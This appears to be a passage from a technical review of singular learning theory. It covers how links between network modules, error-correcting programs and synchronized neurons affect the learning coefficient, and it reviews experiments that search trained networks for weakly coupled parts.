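Suppose the task is y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ + tanh(x₁). One solution reads module 1's variable, with w = a = 1 and u = 0. This fixes a but leaves e free, because the spare unit has no effect when u = 0. The other solution uses the spare unit, with w = 0 and u = e = 1. This fixes e but leaves a free to rise as b falls. The network has six parameters and each solution has one free direction, so both have λ = 5/2 for typical values of the free parameters.

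Here the coupling adds no more to λ than the duplicate it replaces. λ is lower, at 9/4, where a and e both equal 1 and the two units share the task, with w + u = 1. Raising a while lowering e in the right proportion then changes the output only to second order, so this direction adds 1/4 to λ instead of 1/2. The most degenerate solutions to this small task therefore include partly coupled ones.

### Links that suppress small errors

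Some nonlinear links cost less than a linear one because small changes in module 1's variable barely get through. Hold w fixed at a nonzero value, let x₁ be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let

φ(v) = (15v − 10v³ + 3v⁵)/8

This function equals 1 at v = 1 and −1 at v = −1, and its first two derivatives vanish at both points. Near v = 1 it is approximately 1 + 2.5·(v − 1)³, so a 10% error in v changes φ(v) by only about 0.25%. Near the reference parameters, the loss is then approximately

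(ab − 1)² + (c − 1)² + 6.25·w²·(a − 1)⁶

In the coordinates ab − 1, c − 1 and a − 1, the sum rule gives λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/6 = 7/6. Without the link, λ is 1, and with a linear link of fixed strength it is 3/2. The error-suppressing link adds 1/6 to λ, while the linear link adds 1/2. With w = 1 and a cutoff of 0.0001, a can vary by about 0.16 in either direction under the error-suppressing link, compared with 0.01 under the linear link.

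If the change in a link's output is, to leading order, proportional to the kth power of the change in a, the link contributes 1/(2k). A link that is completely flat near its operating point contributes nothing. This happens when module 2 depends only on whether module 1's variable is above a threshold, and the variable is well away from that threshold.

The constrained loss counts these links correctly only if we choose the mediating variable after the suppression. If we choose v = a·x₁, the constrained loss penalizes every change in a, and λ₁,C + λ₂ is 3/2. If we choose φ(v), the penalty grows like the sixth power of a − 1, and the sum is 7/6, the true value. The amount that sharing a variable adds to the sum depends on how precisely the receiving module needs it.

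If w can vary and the inputs are only 1 and −1, the link passes on a single number, w·φ(a), so w can undo any change in a and λ is 3/2 with or without the link. If instead x₁ takes the values ±1 and ±2, and φ is a smoothed rounding function that is equally flat to third order at all four, a change in a changes φ by different proportions at 1 and at 2, and w cannot undo both. The link then raises λ by 1/6, from 3/2 to 5/3. Under the same conditions, the tanh link raised λ by 1/2.

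ReLUs can reduce the number of flat directions lost to a link in a second way, by ignoring some inputs. The argument about features extended Vivek Hebbar's 2022 post *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, which argued that flat directions arise when a network discards information that distinguishes its training inputs, often through ReLUs. Hebbar warned that the Hessian's rank gives only an upper bound on the dimension of the set of solutions. He later wrote that he no longer thought the precise form of his claim was relevant to practical networks, though an approximate form might be.

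The idea applies exactly to a single link. Suppose module 2 takes input from a ReLU unit with ten incoming weights, and the training inputs that turn the unit on span only four dimensions. Keeping the unit's output the same fixes four combinations of the weights. The six remaining combinations can vary slightly, as long as the unit stays off on the other training inputs. A linear unit whose inputs span all ten dimensions would have all ten weights fixed.

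### Programs that tolerate errors

Murfet found the same discount for suppressed errors by studying computer programs. His forum post *Simple versus Short* considers a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads a program from a tape and carries it out step by step. The machine may misread a symbol of the program each time it reads one. The parameters are the probabilities of these misreadings, so an ordinary program is a point in a continuous space, at which all these probabilities are zero.

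Suppose the machine misreads one symbol with probability u, and the program still gives the right output whenever the machine misreads that symbol at most C times. Murfet proves that the terms of the output probability that contain u to the power C or lower then cancel. The chance of a wrong output is therefore at most proportional to u^(C+1), and the loss grows like the square of that chance. An ordinary symbol, with C = 0, adds at most 1/2 to λ. A symbol for which the program corrects two errors, with C = 2, adds at most 1/6, the same bound as for the link that is flat to third order.

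Murfet concludes that, all else being equal, a Bayesian learner prefers programs with error correction to programs of the same length that fit the data equally well without it. λ therefore depends on more than a program's length. An easy way to add error correction is to run a program several times and take a majority vote, but this increases the execution time.

Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, extend the result to errors in many symbols at once. Choose a set of d possible errors and hold the probability of every other error at zero. If the program gives the right output whenever at most C of the chosen errors occur during a run, then

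λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1))

The proof shows that the Taylor series of the loss has no terms of degree lower than 2(C + 1). Near the program, the loss is therefore at most a constant times the distance from the program to the power 2(C + 1), so all points within a distance proportional to ε^(1/(2(C+1))) have loss below ε. In d dimensions, these points fill a volume proportional to ε^(d/(2(C+1))), so the volume formula gives the same bound, λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)). For example, a program that corrects any two of 30 possible errors (C = 2, d = 30) has λ of at most 5, compared with an upper limit of 15 without error correction.

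No program can correct every error, so the set of errors has to be restricted. If the machine misreads the instruction for its last step, it has no later step in which to correct the mistake. Murfet and Troiani therefore make no claim about λ when every error is possible. They also note that the extra instructions needed for error correction can change λ, and that a majority vote helps only if the voting mechanism is protected from errors. The calculation of 7/6 for the error-suppressing link has a similar restriction, because it holds the cross weight fixed.

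Murfet and Troiani also examine a program that first sorts its inputs into two classes and then runs a separate sequence of instructions for each. An error in one sequence does not affect inputs of the other class. On each input, each error has a count of the ways it alone can make the output wrong. The Hessian entry for a pair of errors is twice the average, over inputs, of the product of their counts. If the errors are in different sequences, one count is zero on every input, so the entry is zero. The Hessian therefore has a separate block for each sequence, connected only through the instructions that sort the inputs. This resembles the 2022 table of feature inner products, except that the modules work on different inputs instead of producing different outputs. However, this block structure is a second-order property and does not determine λ.

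It is not known whether training neural networks favors error correction. Murfet suggests looking at the "backup heads" that researchers have observed in transformers, which take over a job when another component fails. Murfet and Troiani cite a suggestion that evolution in a noisy environment tends to produce both error-correcting codes and modularity.

### Neurons that switch on together

Bushnaq and colleagues derive one kind of freedom that depends on a nonlinearity. They call two ReLU neurons in a layer synchronized if they are on for exactly the same training inputs. When a group of synchronized neurons is on, it acts like a small linear layer, and the next layer receives weighted sums of the group's inputs. When the group is off, it contributes nothing.

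We can therefore mix a group of synchronized neurons without changing the network's outputs, by multiplying the weights into the group by an invertible matrix C with no negative entries and the weights out of it by C⁻¹. Each mixed neuron is then on exactly when the original neurons were. In a layer whose incoming weight matrix has full rank, a group of s neurons gives s² free directions, s of which are the rescalings that every ReLU neuron has. Ten neurons give 10 free directions if no two are synchronized, 50 if they form two groups of five, and 100 if all ten are synchronized. The linear 10-10-10 network of rank 10 also has 100 free directions.

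If a group's neurons depend on fewer than s independent combinations of the layer below, s² counts twice the freedoms that come from linear dependence among the activations. Bushnaq and colleagues correct for this by replacing s with the number of independent inputs the group's neurons receive.

In linear networks, module boundaries had no effect on λ. How far this result carries over to ReLU networks depends on which neurons are synchronized. If a neuron in module 1 is synchronized with one in module 2, we can mix the two without changing any output, so the boundary between the modules is partly a choice of coordinates. If the modules read separate inputs, x₁ and x₂, and every combination of those inputs occurs in the data, neurons in different modules can be synchronized only if both are always on or both are always off. Neurons that switch on and off therefore keep the modules distinct,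 while neurons that are always on behave like a linear layer.

Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions in a text, have a similar freedom. A head's attention pattern determines how much it copies from each position. One matrix selects the information to copy and another writes it to its destination. Only the product of the two matrices affects the output, so each head has d² free directions, where d is the head's internal dimension. If two heads in a layer have the same attention pattern on all the training data and their matrices have full rank, each can do part of the other's copying, which adds 2d² free directions. For d = 64, this doubles the two heads' total from 8,192 to 16,384.

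Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect exact synchronization to be common in real models. They propose a measure of approximate synchronization, based on how much the neurons' activations differ when one neuron uses the other's on-off pattern. If the measure is small, mixing the neurons raises the loss in proportion to it.

They also use these freedoms to find descriptions of a network in which fewer variables interact. First, if an activation is a weighted sum of others in its layer, they move its outgoing weights onto those others and set the originals to zero. This removes one interaction for each unit in the next layer. They then change coordinates within each synchronized group, choosing the inverse of a square block of the weight matrix so that this block becomes the identity matrix. For ten neurons in two groups of five, this removes 40 of the 100 interactions with a layer of ten inputs,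 one for each free direction beyond the rescalings. (Bushnaq and colleagues write the second step as a matrix that passes through the ReLU. With negative entries it passes through only if the group keeps its original on-off pattern.)

Repeating the two steps layer by layer gives at least one absent interaction for every free direction that comes from dependent activations or synchronized neurons, not counting the rescalings. The result does not cover free directions that come from dependent sensitivities. A network can also have few interactions in this sense and still have no weakly coupled parts, because the second step removes interactions inside each group's own block and can leave every neuron connected to the inputs outside that block.

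Bushnaq and colleagues derive most of these results only for fully connected networks. They state that the results extend to transformers but give an argument only for attention heads. They also call their procedure for removing interactions cumbersome when the dependences are only approximate, and propose a different change of basis for practical use.

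## How strong a coupling must be to count

In the networks above, λ depends on whether a link is present but not on how strong it is. The tanh link raises λ from 3/2 to 2 whether its weight is 1 or one millionth. Training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero, so by this measure practically every pair of modules in a trained network is fully coupled. We can distinguish weak coupling from strong only at nonzero ε, not in the limit ε → 0.

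Bushnaq and colleagues have another reason to use a nonzero cutoff. They think of a trained network as an algorithm plus noise left over from incomplete training. In one small transformer trained on modular addition, for example, deleting certain parts improves the loss. They want to count the networks with and without such parts as the same solution, which requires a cutoff about as large as the noise.

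### The learning coefficient at a finite cutoff

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore define the learning coefficient at a particular cutoff:

λ(ε) = ε · d/dε log V(ε)

λ(ε) is the slope of log V against log ε at the cutoff ε, and the effective parameter count at that cutoff is 2λ(ε). If V is a pure power law in ε, the slope is the same at every cutoff. Otherwise it changes as ε shrinks.

Their example has one parameter w and the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is much smaller than 1. The two terms are equal at w = c, where each is c⁴. For cutoffs well above c⁴ the quartic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2ε^(1/4) and the slope is 1/4. For cutoffs well below c⁴ the quadratic term dominates, so V(ε) ≈ 2√ε/c and the slope is 1/2. With c = 0.1 the change happens around ε = 0.0001:

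| Cutoff ε | V(ε) | λ(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.617 | 0.26 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.157 | 0.36 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.020 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0.50 |

The paper gives different values, c^(1/4) for the crossover and 2√ε/c² for the volume below it, and both are mistakes. For c = 0.1 the printed crossover is 0.56, but the quartic term is already about ten times the quadratic one at a cutoff of 0.01. The printed volume at ε = 10⁻⁶ is 0.2, which would mean that every w between −0.1 and 0.1 has a loss below the cutoff. The loss at w = 0.1 is actually 0.0002, 200 times the cutoff. These mistakes don't affect the example's conclusion that λ(ε) moves from 1/4 to 1/2.

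The factor 1/c also follows from a general formula in *From Global to Local* (2025). At a minimum with a full-rank Hessian H in d dimensions, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the determinant of H. Here H is 2c², so the volume is proportional to √ε/c. The coupling strength therefore changes only the factor in front of the power law.

### The logarithmic rule

Bushnaq and colleagues ask which network has the lower effective parameter count, one whose modules share a single strong link or one whose modules share two weak links.

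Suppose module 2 reads the mediating variables v₁ to v_m, each through a single weight w₁ to w_m that stays fixed. If a change in module 1 alters vᵢ, module 2's output changes roughly in proportion to wᵢ, and the loss in proportion to wᵢ². Let Dᵢ be the average squared change in vᵢ over the training inputs. The constrained loss, weighted by link strength, is then

L₁,C = L₁ + w₁²·D₁ + … + w_m²·D_m

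The loss stays below ε only if each Dᵢ stays below ε/wᵢ². If wᵢ is at most √ε, Dᵢ can be as large as 1, so the link doesn't restrict a variable whose size is around 1. If wᵢ is larger, the link restricts module 1 exactly as much as a link of weight 1 would if the cutoff were loosened to ε/wᵢ².

Next, assume that a link of weight 1 removes γ̃ degrees of freedom, so that it multiplies the low-loss volume by about ε^(γ̃/2). A link of weight w then multiplies the volume by

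(ε/w²)^(γ̃/2) = (√ε/w)^γ̃

Bushnaq and colleagues write w as a power of the cutoff, w = ε^k with k between 0 and 1/2, which turns the factor into ε^((1−2k)γ̃/2). They read the number of degrees of freedom off the exponent:

γ = (1 − 2k)·γ̃ = γ̃ · log(w/√ε) / log(1/√ε)

A link of weight 1 removes all γ̃ degrees of freedom and a link of weight √ε removes none. For weights in between, the number removed varies logarithmically with the weight.

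If the links are independent, their volume factors multiply, so their logarithms add. Two links of weights w₁ and w₂ are equivalent to a single link of weight w_B when

log(w_B/√ε) = log(w₁/√ε) + log(w₂/√ε)

At ε = 10⁻⁴, √ε is 0.01. A link of 0.05 is five times this threshold and cuts the volume to a fifth. Two of them cut it to a twenty-fifth, the same as one link of 0.25. At ε = 10⁻⁶ each link of 0.05 is 50 times the threshold, and it takes a single link of 2.5 to match the pair. (This is outside the range of weights for which Bushnaq and colleagues state the rule, but the volume argument still applies.)

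The ranking of networks therefore depends on the cutoff. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the pair of weak links has a smaller penalty than a single link of 0.5, a factor of 25 compared with 50. At ε = 10⁻⁶, the pair has the larger penalty, 2,500 compared with 500. The order switches at ε = 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. As the cutoff goes to zero, the number of links eventually matters more than their strength.

### Slope and volume

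The rule for γ does not agree with the definition of λ(ε). In a trained network, w stays fixed as the cutoff shrinks, so the volume factor (√ε/w)^γ̃ is a constant times ε^(γ̃/2). The slope λ(ε) is therefore higher by γ̃/2 at every cutoff well below w², and unchanged at every cutoff well above it. For a link that fixes one direction, the slope jumps by 1/2 near ε = w², for every w. The intermediate values of γ appear only because writing w = ε^k makes the link weaker as the cutoff falls.

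What does grow logarithmically is the log-volume cost, the amount by which the link lowers the logarithm of the low-loss volume:

log-volume cost = γ̃ · log(w/√ε), for w above √ε

If ε = 1/n, where n is the number of data points, the penalty for fixing one direction is log(w√n). The paper's γ is this penalty divided by log(1/√ε), so γ is the average of the jump over all cutoffs from 1 down to ε, on a logarithmic scale. For example, with w = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁴, the slope is higher for cutoffs between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴. That is half of the range from 1 to 10⁻⁴ on the logarithmic scale, so γ is half of γ̃.

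So the rule for adding links still holds, because it only uses volumes. But it compares reductions in log-volume, not effective parameter counts as Bushnaq and colleagues define them. Under their definition, two links well above the threshold remove twice as many degrees of freedom as one, regardless of how strong each link is.

### A check on the tanh link

Bushnaq and colleagues do not test the rule on a specific network. The following new calculation does so for the four-parameter network with the adjustable tanh link, y₂ = c·x₂ + w·tanh(a·x₁), with the same inputs and range of a (1/2 to 2) as before, and w = w* in the reference network. For each value of a, the settings of the other three parameters with loss below ε form a ball in suitable coordinates. Its squared radius is ε − w*²·R(a), where R(a) is the part of the average squared change in tanh(a·x₁) that no adjustment of w can cancel.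 Integrating over a gives the volume. The ratio of the volumes with and without the link depends only on w*/√ε.

For a weak link with w* = 0.1 the results are:

| Cutoff ε | w*/√ε | λ(ε) | Volume without link ÷ volume with link | Log-volume cost | log(w*/√ε) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 2.0 | 19 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
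| 10⁻⁸ | 1,000 | 2.0 | 190 | 5.3 | 6.9 |

The slope rises from 1.5 to 2.0 within a hundredfold reduction in the cutoff and then stays there, but the log-volume penalty keeps rising by 2.3 for each further hundredfold reduction, as the rule predicts. A link with w* = 0.01 would show the same change in slope at cutoffs a hundred times smaller.

The rule overstates the effect on the loss by a constant, about 1.7. The link begins to matter when w* is about five times √ε, because adjusting w cancels most of the effect of a, and only a limited range of a can be lost. So √ε gives the right scale for the threshold but not its exact position.

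### Which quantity matters for what

The log-volume penalty determines how much weight a Bayesian learner gives a solution. The tanh link with w* = 0.1 adds one effective parameter, so the formula λ·log n gives a penalty of 6.9 at n = 1,000,000. The actual penalty is about 3.0. The difference comes from terms that do not grow with n. The standard free energy formula omits these terms, but they can have a large effect when links are weak. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) derives a similar formula for reinforcement learning and notes that the constant terms due to the prior can play a significant role at low n, but does not pursue them.

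The effect of a coupling can also be measured in bits. A link of weight w that fixes one direction requires log₂(w/√ε) extra bits to specify module 1's parameters to the precision module 2 needs. That is 6.6 bits for w = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) proves that, in the limit of much data, some two-part code for a singular model has an excess length that involves the LLC. It also finds that LLC estimates for the Pythia language models track how well the models can be compressed, for instance by rounding their weights.

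A Bayesian learner's expected error on the next data point equals the increase in its average free energy when that point arrives. A link well above the threshold contributes log(w√n) to the free energy, and this term grows with n at a rate of 1/(2n). The rate does not depend on w, so such a link adds the same prediction error per data point whether it is weak or strong.

Watanabe and Amari worked out the transition exactly for a similar model in *The Effect of Singularities in a Learning Machine*. The model's output is a·(b₁e₁(x) + … + b_N e_N(x)) plus noise, where the e's are fixed, uncorrelated functions of the input. If the true output is zero, the model is at a crossing like that of a²b². They let the true output shrink like 1/√n, so that its strength s, measured in units of 1/√n, stays fixed as n grows. This s corresponds to w√n. They then computed the Bayesian prediction error and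 multiplied it by 2n to get an effective parameter count.

At s = 0 the count is 1. As s grows the count approaches N, and for large s it is approximately

N − (N − 1)(N − 3)/s²

The count levels off instead of growing with log s. For N between 4 and 6, it approaches N from below. For example, the formula gives 5.85 for N = 6 and s = 10. For N = 2, the count exceeds 2 once s is above 2.8.

They also compared this model with the simpler model whose output is always zero. For any fixed s, when n is large, comparing free energies selects the simpler model with probability one, because the extra parameters improve the fit by a fixed amount while their penalty grows with log n. The model with the lowest free energy is therefore not always the one that predicts best, and a Bayesian comparison discards a coupling of order 1/√n.

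Two other works define an effective parameter count that varies with the amount of data. *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (2017) introduced the "learning capacity", an analogue of heat capacity that measures how fast the test loss falls as data are added. For singular models, it tends to λ as the amount of data grows. *Learning Capacity* (2023) develops it as an effective dimension and shows that it equals half the rank of the Hessian when the loss is quadratic. Like the slope, the learning capacity is a rate of change, and it would also miss the difference between a weak link and a strong one.

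In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) later derived an upper bound on the prediction error of Bayesian learning in neural networks and related it to the volumes V(ε). The bound also holds when the training and test data come from different distributions.

### Independent links and equal costs

Bushnaq and colleagues call the rule a rough approximation and a starting guess, because its assumptions will rarely hold in real networks.

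The links have to be independent. If two links of weights w₁ and w₂ read the same variable and affect separate outputs of module 2, their penalties are w₁²·D and w₂²·D for the same D, so together they act like one link of weight √(w₁² + w₂²). Two such links of 0.05 would be equivalent to one of 0.07, instead of the 0.25 that independent links would give at ε = 10⁻⁴. Real mediating variables are likely to fall between these two cases.

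Every link is also assumed to remove the same number of degrees of freedom at full strength. This fails in an earlier example, where reading the hidden activation h₁ fixed ten weights and reading h₂ as well fixed only two more. Without the assumption, each link has its own γ̃, and the links' total contribution is the sum of γ̃ᵢ·log(wᵢ/√ε). At ε = 10⁻⁴, a link of weight 0.05 that fixes ten directions contributes 16.1, while a link of weight 1 that fixes two contributes 9.2. For the error-suppressing link that is flat to third order, γ̃ is 1/3.

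The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the variable it multiplies. ReLU rescaling can make a mediating variable ten times larger and its outgoing weight ten times smaller without changing the network's function, yet under the rule the rescaled network would be more weakly coupled. It makes more sense to measure the strength of a link by w times the typical size of the variable.

The same threshold applies inside a layer. Some combinations of a layer's activations barely vary over the training data. If a combination has typical size σ, the weights that multiply it can move by about √ε/σ before the loss changes by ε. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that each combination with σ below √ε lowers the effective parameter count by one for each unit in the next layer, just as an exact linear dependence would.

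### Choosing the cutoff

Bushnaq and colleagues call the choice of ε an open problem and suggest that it should depend on the question being studied. For instance, researchers who train several networks on the same task from different random starting points could set ε to about the size of the variation between those networks.

Setting ε = 1/n, where n is the number of data points, gives a much stricter standard. The threshold weight √ε is 0.01 for 10,000 data points and one millionth for a trillion, at which point nearly every link counts. The cutoff 1/n is right for a Bayesian learner, but the corresponding cutoff for gradient descent is unclear.

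Researchers who estimate the LLC of real networks already use a loose, finite cutoff. The standard method takes noisy steps around the trained parameters and measures how far the loss rises on average. The inverse temperature, β, controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss. The estimate is nβ times the average rise, so it behaves like the slope λ(ε) at a cutoff of around 1/(nβ). Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report using nβ = 10 for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30. These give cutoffs of about 0.1 and 0.03, so a link whose disturbance changes the loss by much less than that will barely affect the estimate.

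Chen and Murfet prove a related result for patterns in the data. They break the distribution of text into components, ordered by size, and remove the small ones. A frequent pair of adjacent words gives a large component and a rare pair a small one. If the network's gradients and predicted log-probabilities hardly depend on the removed components, the LLC estimates with and without them are nearly the same. They describe β as a resolution dial because the bound on the difference grows with β, so a higher β picks up rarer patterns.

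The theorem's conditions may not hold in practice. With their settings for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curvature of the loss would have to stay below 30, but the only comparison they found was a small image network whose largest curvature was about 150. They also noted that work on transformers had hardly studied β except to tune the sampler. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) has since reported that how individual language-model components respond to such sampling depends on the scale of the perturbation.

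Measuring how much a link reduces the log-volume would require adding up the slope over a range of temperatures or estimating the volume itself. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) estimates the volume of the parameter region around a trained network where the loss stays below a finite cutoff. This loss can be the KL divergence from the trained network, which is similar to the behavioral loss. The method needs only a few samples, whereas the noisy-step method has to run until the sampler settles down.

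## Searching trained networks for weakly coupled parts

We chose the modules in the examples so far, but in a trained network we have to find them. The logarithmic rule suggests how. We can draw the network as a graph, with a node for each variable in each layer and an edge for each interaction between variables in adjacent layers. Dividing the nodes into modules cuts the edges between modules. Bushnaq and colleagues propose searching for the division that minimizes the sum of log(w/√ε) over the cut edges, where w is the strength of the interaction. They treat edges weaker than √ε as absent.

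With √ε = 0.01, for example, the search would cut one edge of strength 1 rather than three edges of strength 0.05, because the single edge adds log 100, or about 4.6, to the total being minimized, and the three weaker edges add about 4.8 together.

The sum needs a term to balance it, because a single module that contains the whole network cuts no edges and makes the sum zero. In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested the proposal by passing the logarithms to the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding clusters in graphs. The algorithm maximizes the total edge strength inside modules, minus the amount expected there if each node spread its edges over the graph at random. In place of √ε, they used the smallest edge that must be kept for the network to stay accurate.

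This score counts edges, but the argument about free directions depends on the number of mediating variables. Suppose ten units in module 2 each read the same variable of module 1 through a weight of 0.1. If they affect separate outputs, they act like one link of strength 0.32, which would add about 3.5 to the score. Counted as ten separate edges, they add 23. Bushnaq and colleagues would have preferred to count the nodes that must be removed to separate two modules, but they had no efficient way to compute this. They call their modularity analysis a first proof of concept.

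### Neurons as nodes

*Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) looked for clusters in the simplest graph of a network, which has neurons as nodes and weights as edges. It measured how much of the weight runs between clusters and tested whether training alone reduces it. Networks trained on random data they couldn't learn were no more clusterable than randomly initialized ones, even after 1,000 passes through the data. Pruning, which deletes small weights, made them more clusterable only because it left fewer weights. The paper concluded from these runs, and from others in which the networks could memorize their data, that modularity is a by-product of learning or memorizing and not an automatic result of training.

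Filan and colleagues extended the measurements in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) to convolutional networks, including well-known image classifiers that other researchers had trained. Trained networks were often more clusterable than randomly initialized ones. Filan and colleagues also made fully connected networks more clusterable, with little loss of accuracy, by adding a penalty during training or using a special initialization.

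A network can be more clusterable than a random one and still have strong connections between its clusters. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured the fraction of a layer's squared weights that lies inside clusters. With k clusters of equal size, random weights score about 1/k. When they split a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) into two clusters, it scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 for random weights. Grouping weights by how similarly training updated them helped a little, but the clusters remained "highly enmeshed". They report similar results for a small Pythia language model.

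Their measure also counts weak connections less than the logarithmic rule does. In a layer with 100 weights of 1 inside its clusters and 100 weights of 0.1 between them, the clusters contain 99% of the squared weight. But if the threshold √ε is 0.01, each weak weight is ten times the threshold, and the weak weights account for a third of the sum of logarithms. So even a score near 1 would not show that two clusters are weakly coupled at a strict cutoff.

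Golechha and colleagues then trained networks to be separable by rewarding a high score. They divided layers into four equal blocks of neurons, chosen arbitrarily, and let training adapt. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully separated. In other networks the separation had mixed effects:

- On CIFAR-10, some blocks specialized. One was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks. However, blocks of an ordinary network specialized as well.
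- In Gemma, a language model from Google, blocks hardly specialized by type of chemistry question, with or without the reward. The separated model also performed worse.
- In GPT-2, no single block of the separated model could predict the right answer for 80% of the samples. The ordinary model did better with one block at a time.

The clearest gain was smaller circuits. For each CIFAR-10 class, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection that the network didn't need to recognize that class. The remaining circuits had, on average, 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the separated one. Separation can delete at most 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, so the difference must come from how the remaining ones were reorganized. They still concluded that separate modules did not bring the interpretability benefits they had expected, and they suspect that their measure works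 at the wrong level of detail.

Golechha and colleagues also describe how separation reduces the room a layer has for features. Networks appear to store more features than a layer has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, nearly perpendicular to the others, which is called superposition. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the width of the layer. The lemma they use guarantees room for about 26 billion directions in a layer of 768 neurons at a tolerance of 0.5, but for only about 1,600 if the layer is split into four separate blocks of 192. They present the smaller number as a help to interpretability, since there are fewer places to search for features. It is also a reason to keep the neurons connected in a network that needs many features at once.

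### Removing the arbitrary coordinates

A network can also have modules that don't show up in a graph of its neurons. In the linear networks above, a change of hidden-layer coordinates could make every unit mix two modules, so that no division of the units would separate them. Real networks have a similar problem, because many of their neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for a new set of coordinates for each layer, which they call the interaction basis. They start from the Hessian of the behavioral loss, whose entries combine activations and sensitivities. They assume that activations and sensitivities can be averaged separately over the training inputs and that different layers don't affect each other's entries. Earlier work had tested both assumptions on small networks, but Bushnaq and colleagues call them strong. Under these assumptions,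 the Hessian of a layer splits into one matrix for its activations and one for its sensitivities. They choose the interaction basis to make both matrices diagonal.

The original version measures how strongly each direction affects the network's final output. The local interaction basis measures its effect on the next layer instead, which should leave fewer interactions between neighboring layers and is cheaper to compute. It starts at the output, where it only centers and rotates the activations, and works backward. In each earlier layer it takes four steps:

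1. Subtract each activation's mean and rotate to the principal components, which are directions whose activations are uncorrelated over the data.
2. Drop directions that barely vary and rescale the others to variance 1. This is called whitening.
3. Compute the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to these directions, on every data point. Stack the tables into one tall matrix and rotate to its right singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions sorted by how strongly they affect the next layer.
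4. Drop directions with no effect and multiply each of the others by its singular value, so that a feature's size reflects its importance.

Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations u + v and u − v, where u and v are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The next layer reads only their sum, 2u. In the neuron graph, both neurons connect to the next layer. After whitening, both still affect the next layer equally, so the singular vectors are their normalized sum, with singular value 2, and their normalized difference, with singular value 0. The local interaction basis keeps one feature, 2u. It drops v, which principal component analysis (PCA) alone would have kept because v accounts for half of the layer's variance.

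Changing a layer's coordinates beforehand doesn't change the result, except possibly the signs of the features. After whitening, any two versions of the layer differ only by a rotation, which the second rotation cancels. The result can differ when two directions are exactly equally important, because the method then doesn't determine which pair of axes to use for them.

For linear networks, Bushnaq and colleagues prove that the local basis makes every transition between layers diagonal, so each feature connects to only one feature in the next layer. Two separate 5-5-5 modules of full rank therefore turn into ten chains, and so does a dense 10-10-10 network of rank 10. The search can't recover the original two modules, but they also have the same learning coefficient as the dense network. Nonlinear networks have no such guarantee. The singular vectors give the sparsest interactions for any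 single data point, but for a whole dataset they are a guess.

### Tests on small networks

In the companion experiments, Bushnaq and colleagues measured how strongly one feature affects another with integrated gradients, which add up the effect as the layer's activations grow from zero to their actual values. They took the root mean square of this effect over the dataset. They then removed edges, weakest first, and counted how many the network needed to perform about as well as before. To remove an edge, they recomputed the receiving feature as if the sending feature were zero, while every other receiving feature kept its usual input. They used PCA as the baseline.

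The first test used five one-layer transformers trained to add two numbers modulo 113. Such networks represent the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, so a good method should find one module for each frequency. All five transformers needed fewer edges across the attention layer in the local interaction basis than under PCA, but only three did across the fully connected layer. The local interaction basis was better at leaving out information that the network doesn't use. By manual inspection, three of its features between the two layers seemed to have no effect downstream, compared with 14 for PCA. In four of the five networks, though, PCA gave as many features dominated by a single frequency as the local interaction basis did, or slightly more.

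In the network with the simplest graph, the modules mostly separated the frequencies. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this network for its clarity and tuned a setting of the Leiden algorithm to get this result. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and they concluded that their search did not work reliably.

The second test used five fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. Their accuracy was 47 to 48%, typical of such simple networks. In all five, the local interaction basis needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers. In the network described in most detail, keeping 25 edges between each pair of layers preserved the original accuracy to within 0.1 percentage points.

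One path through this graph was much stronger than the rest, and it separated animals from vehicles. In each layer, a single feature accounted for nearly all of this separation, whereas PCA spread it over several features. The last layer's feature had an AUROC (the probability of ranking a random animal and a random vehicle in the right order) of 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the whole network.

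The animal-or-vehicle label explained only 54% of the feature's variance, so the rest could have come from a second function. Bushnaq and colleagues checked by replacing the feature's value on each image with its average for the correct group. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the replacement gives the network the correct animal-or-vehicle label. But if the remaining variation had carried other useful information, removing it should have lowered accuracy.

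### Weak results on language models

The basis was much less useful for GPT-2 small, a language model with 85 million parameters. The first four features in the basis tracked a word's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but that pattern didn't explain the text that activated it moderately. PCA's features were about as hard to interpret.

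Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in both bases while raising the loss by less than 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary and fairly large. The local interaction basis was slightly better in some layers, but the results were noisy. Removing 95% of the edges from a graph with 768 features on each side would still leave about 29,000. The researchers could not interpret the edges across attention and fully connected layers, and found no evidence of modules.

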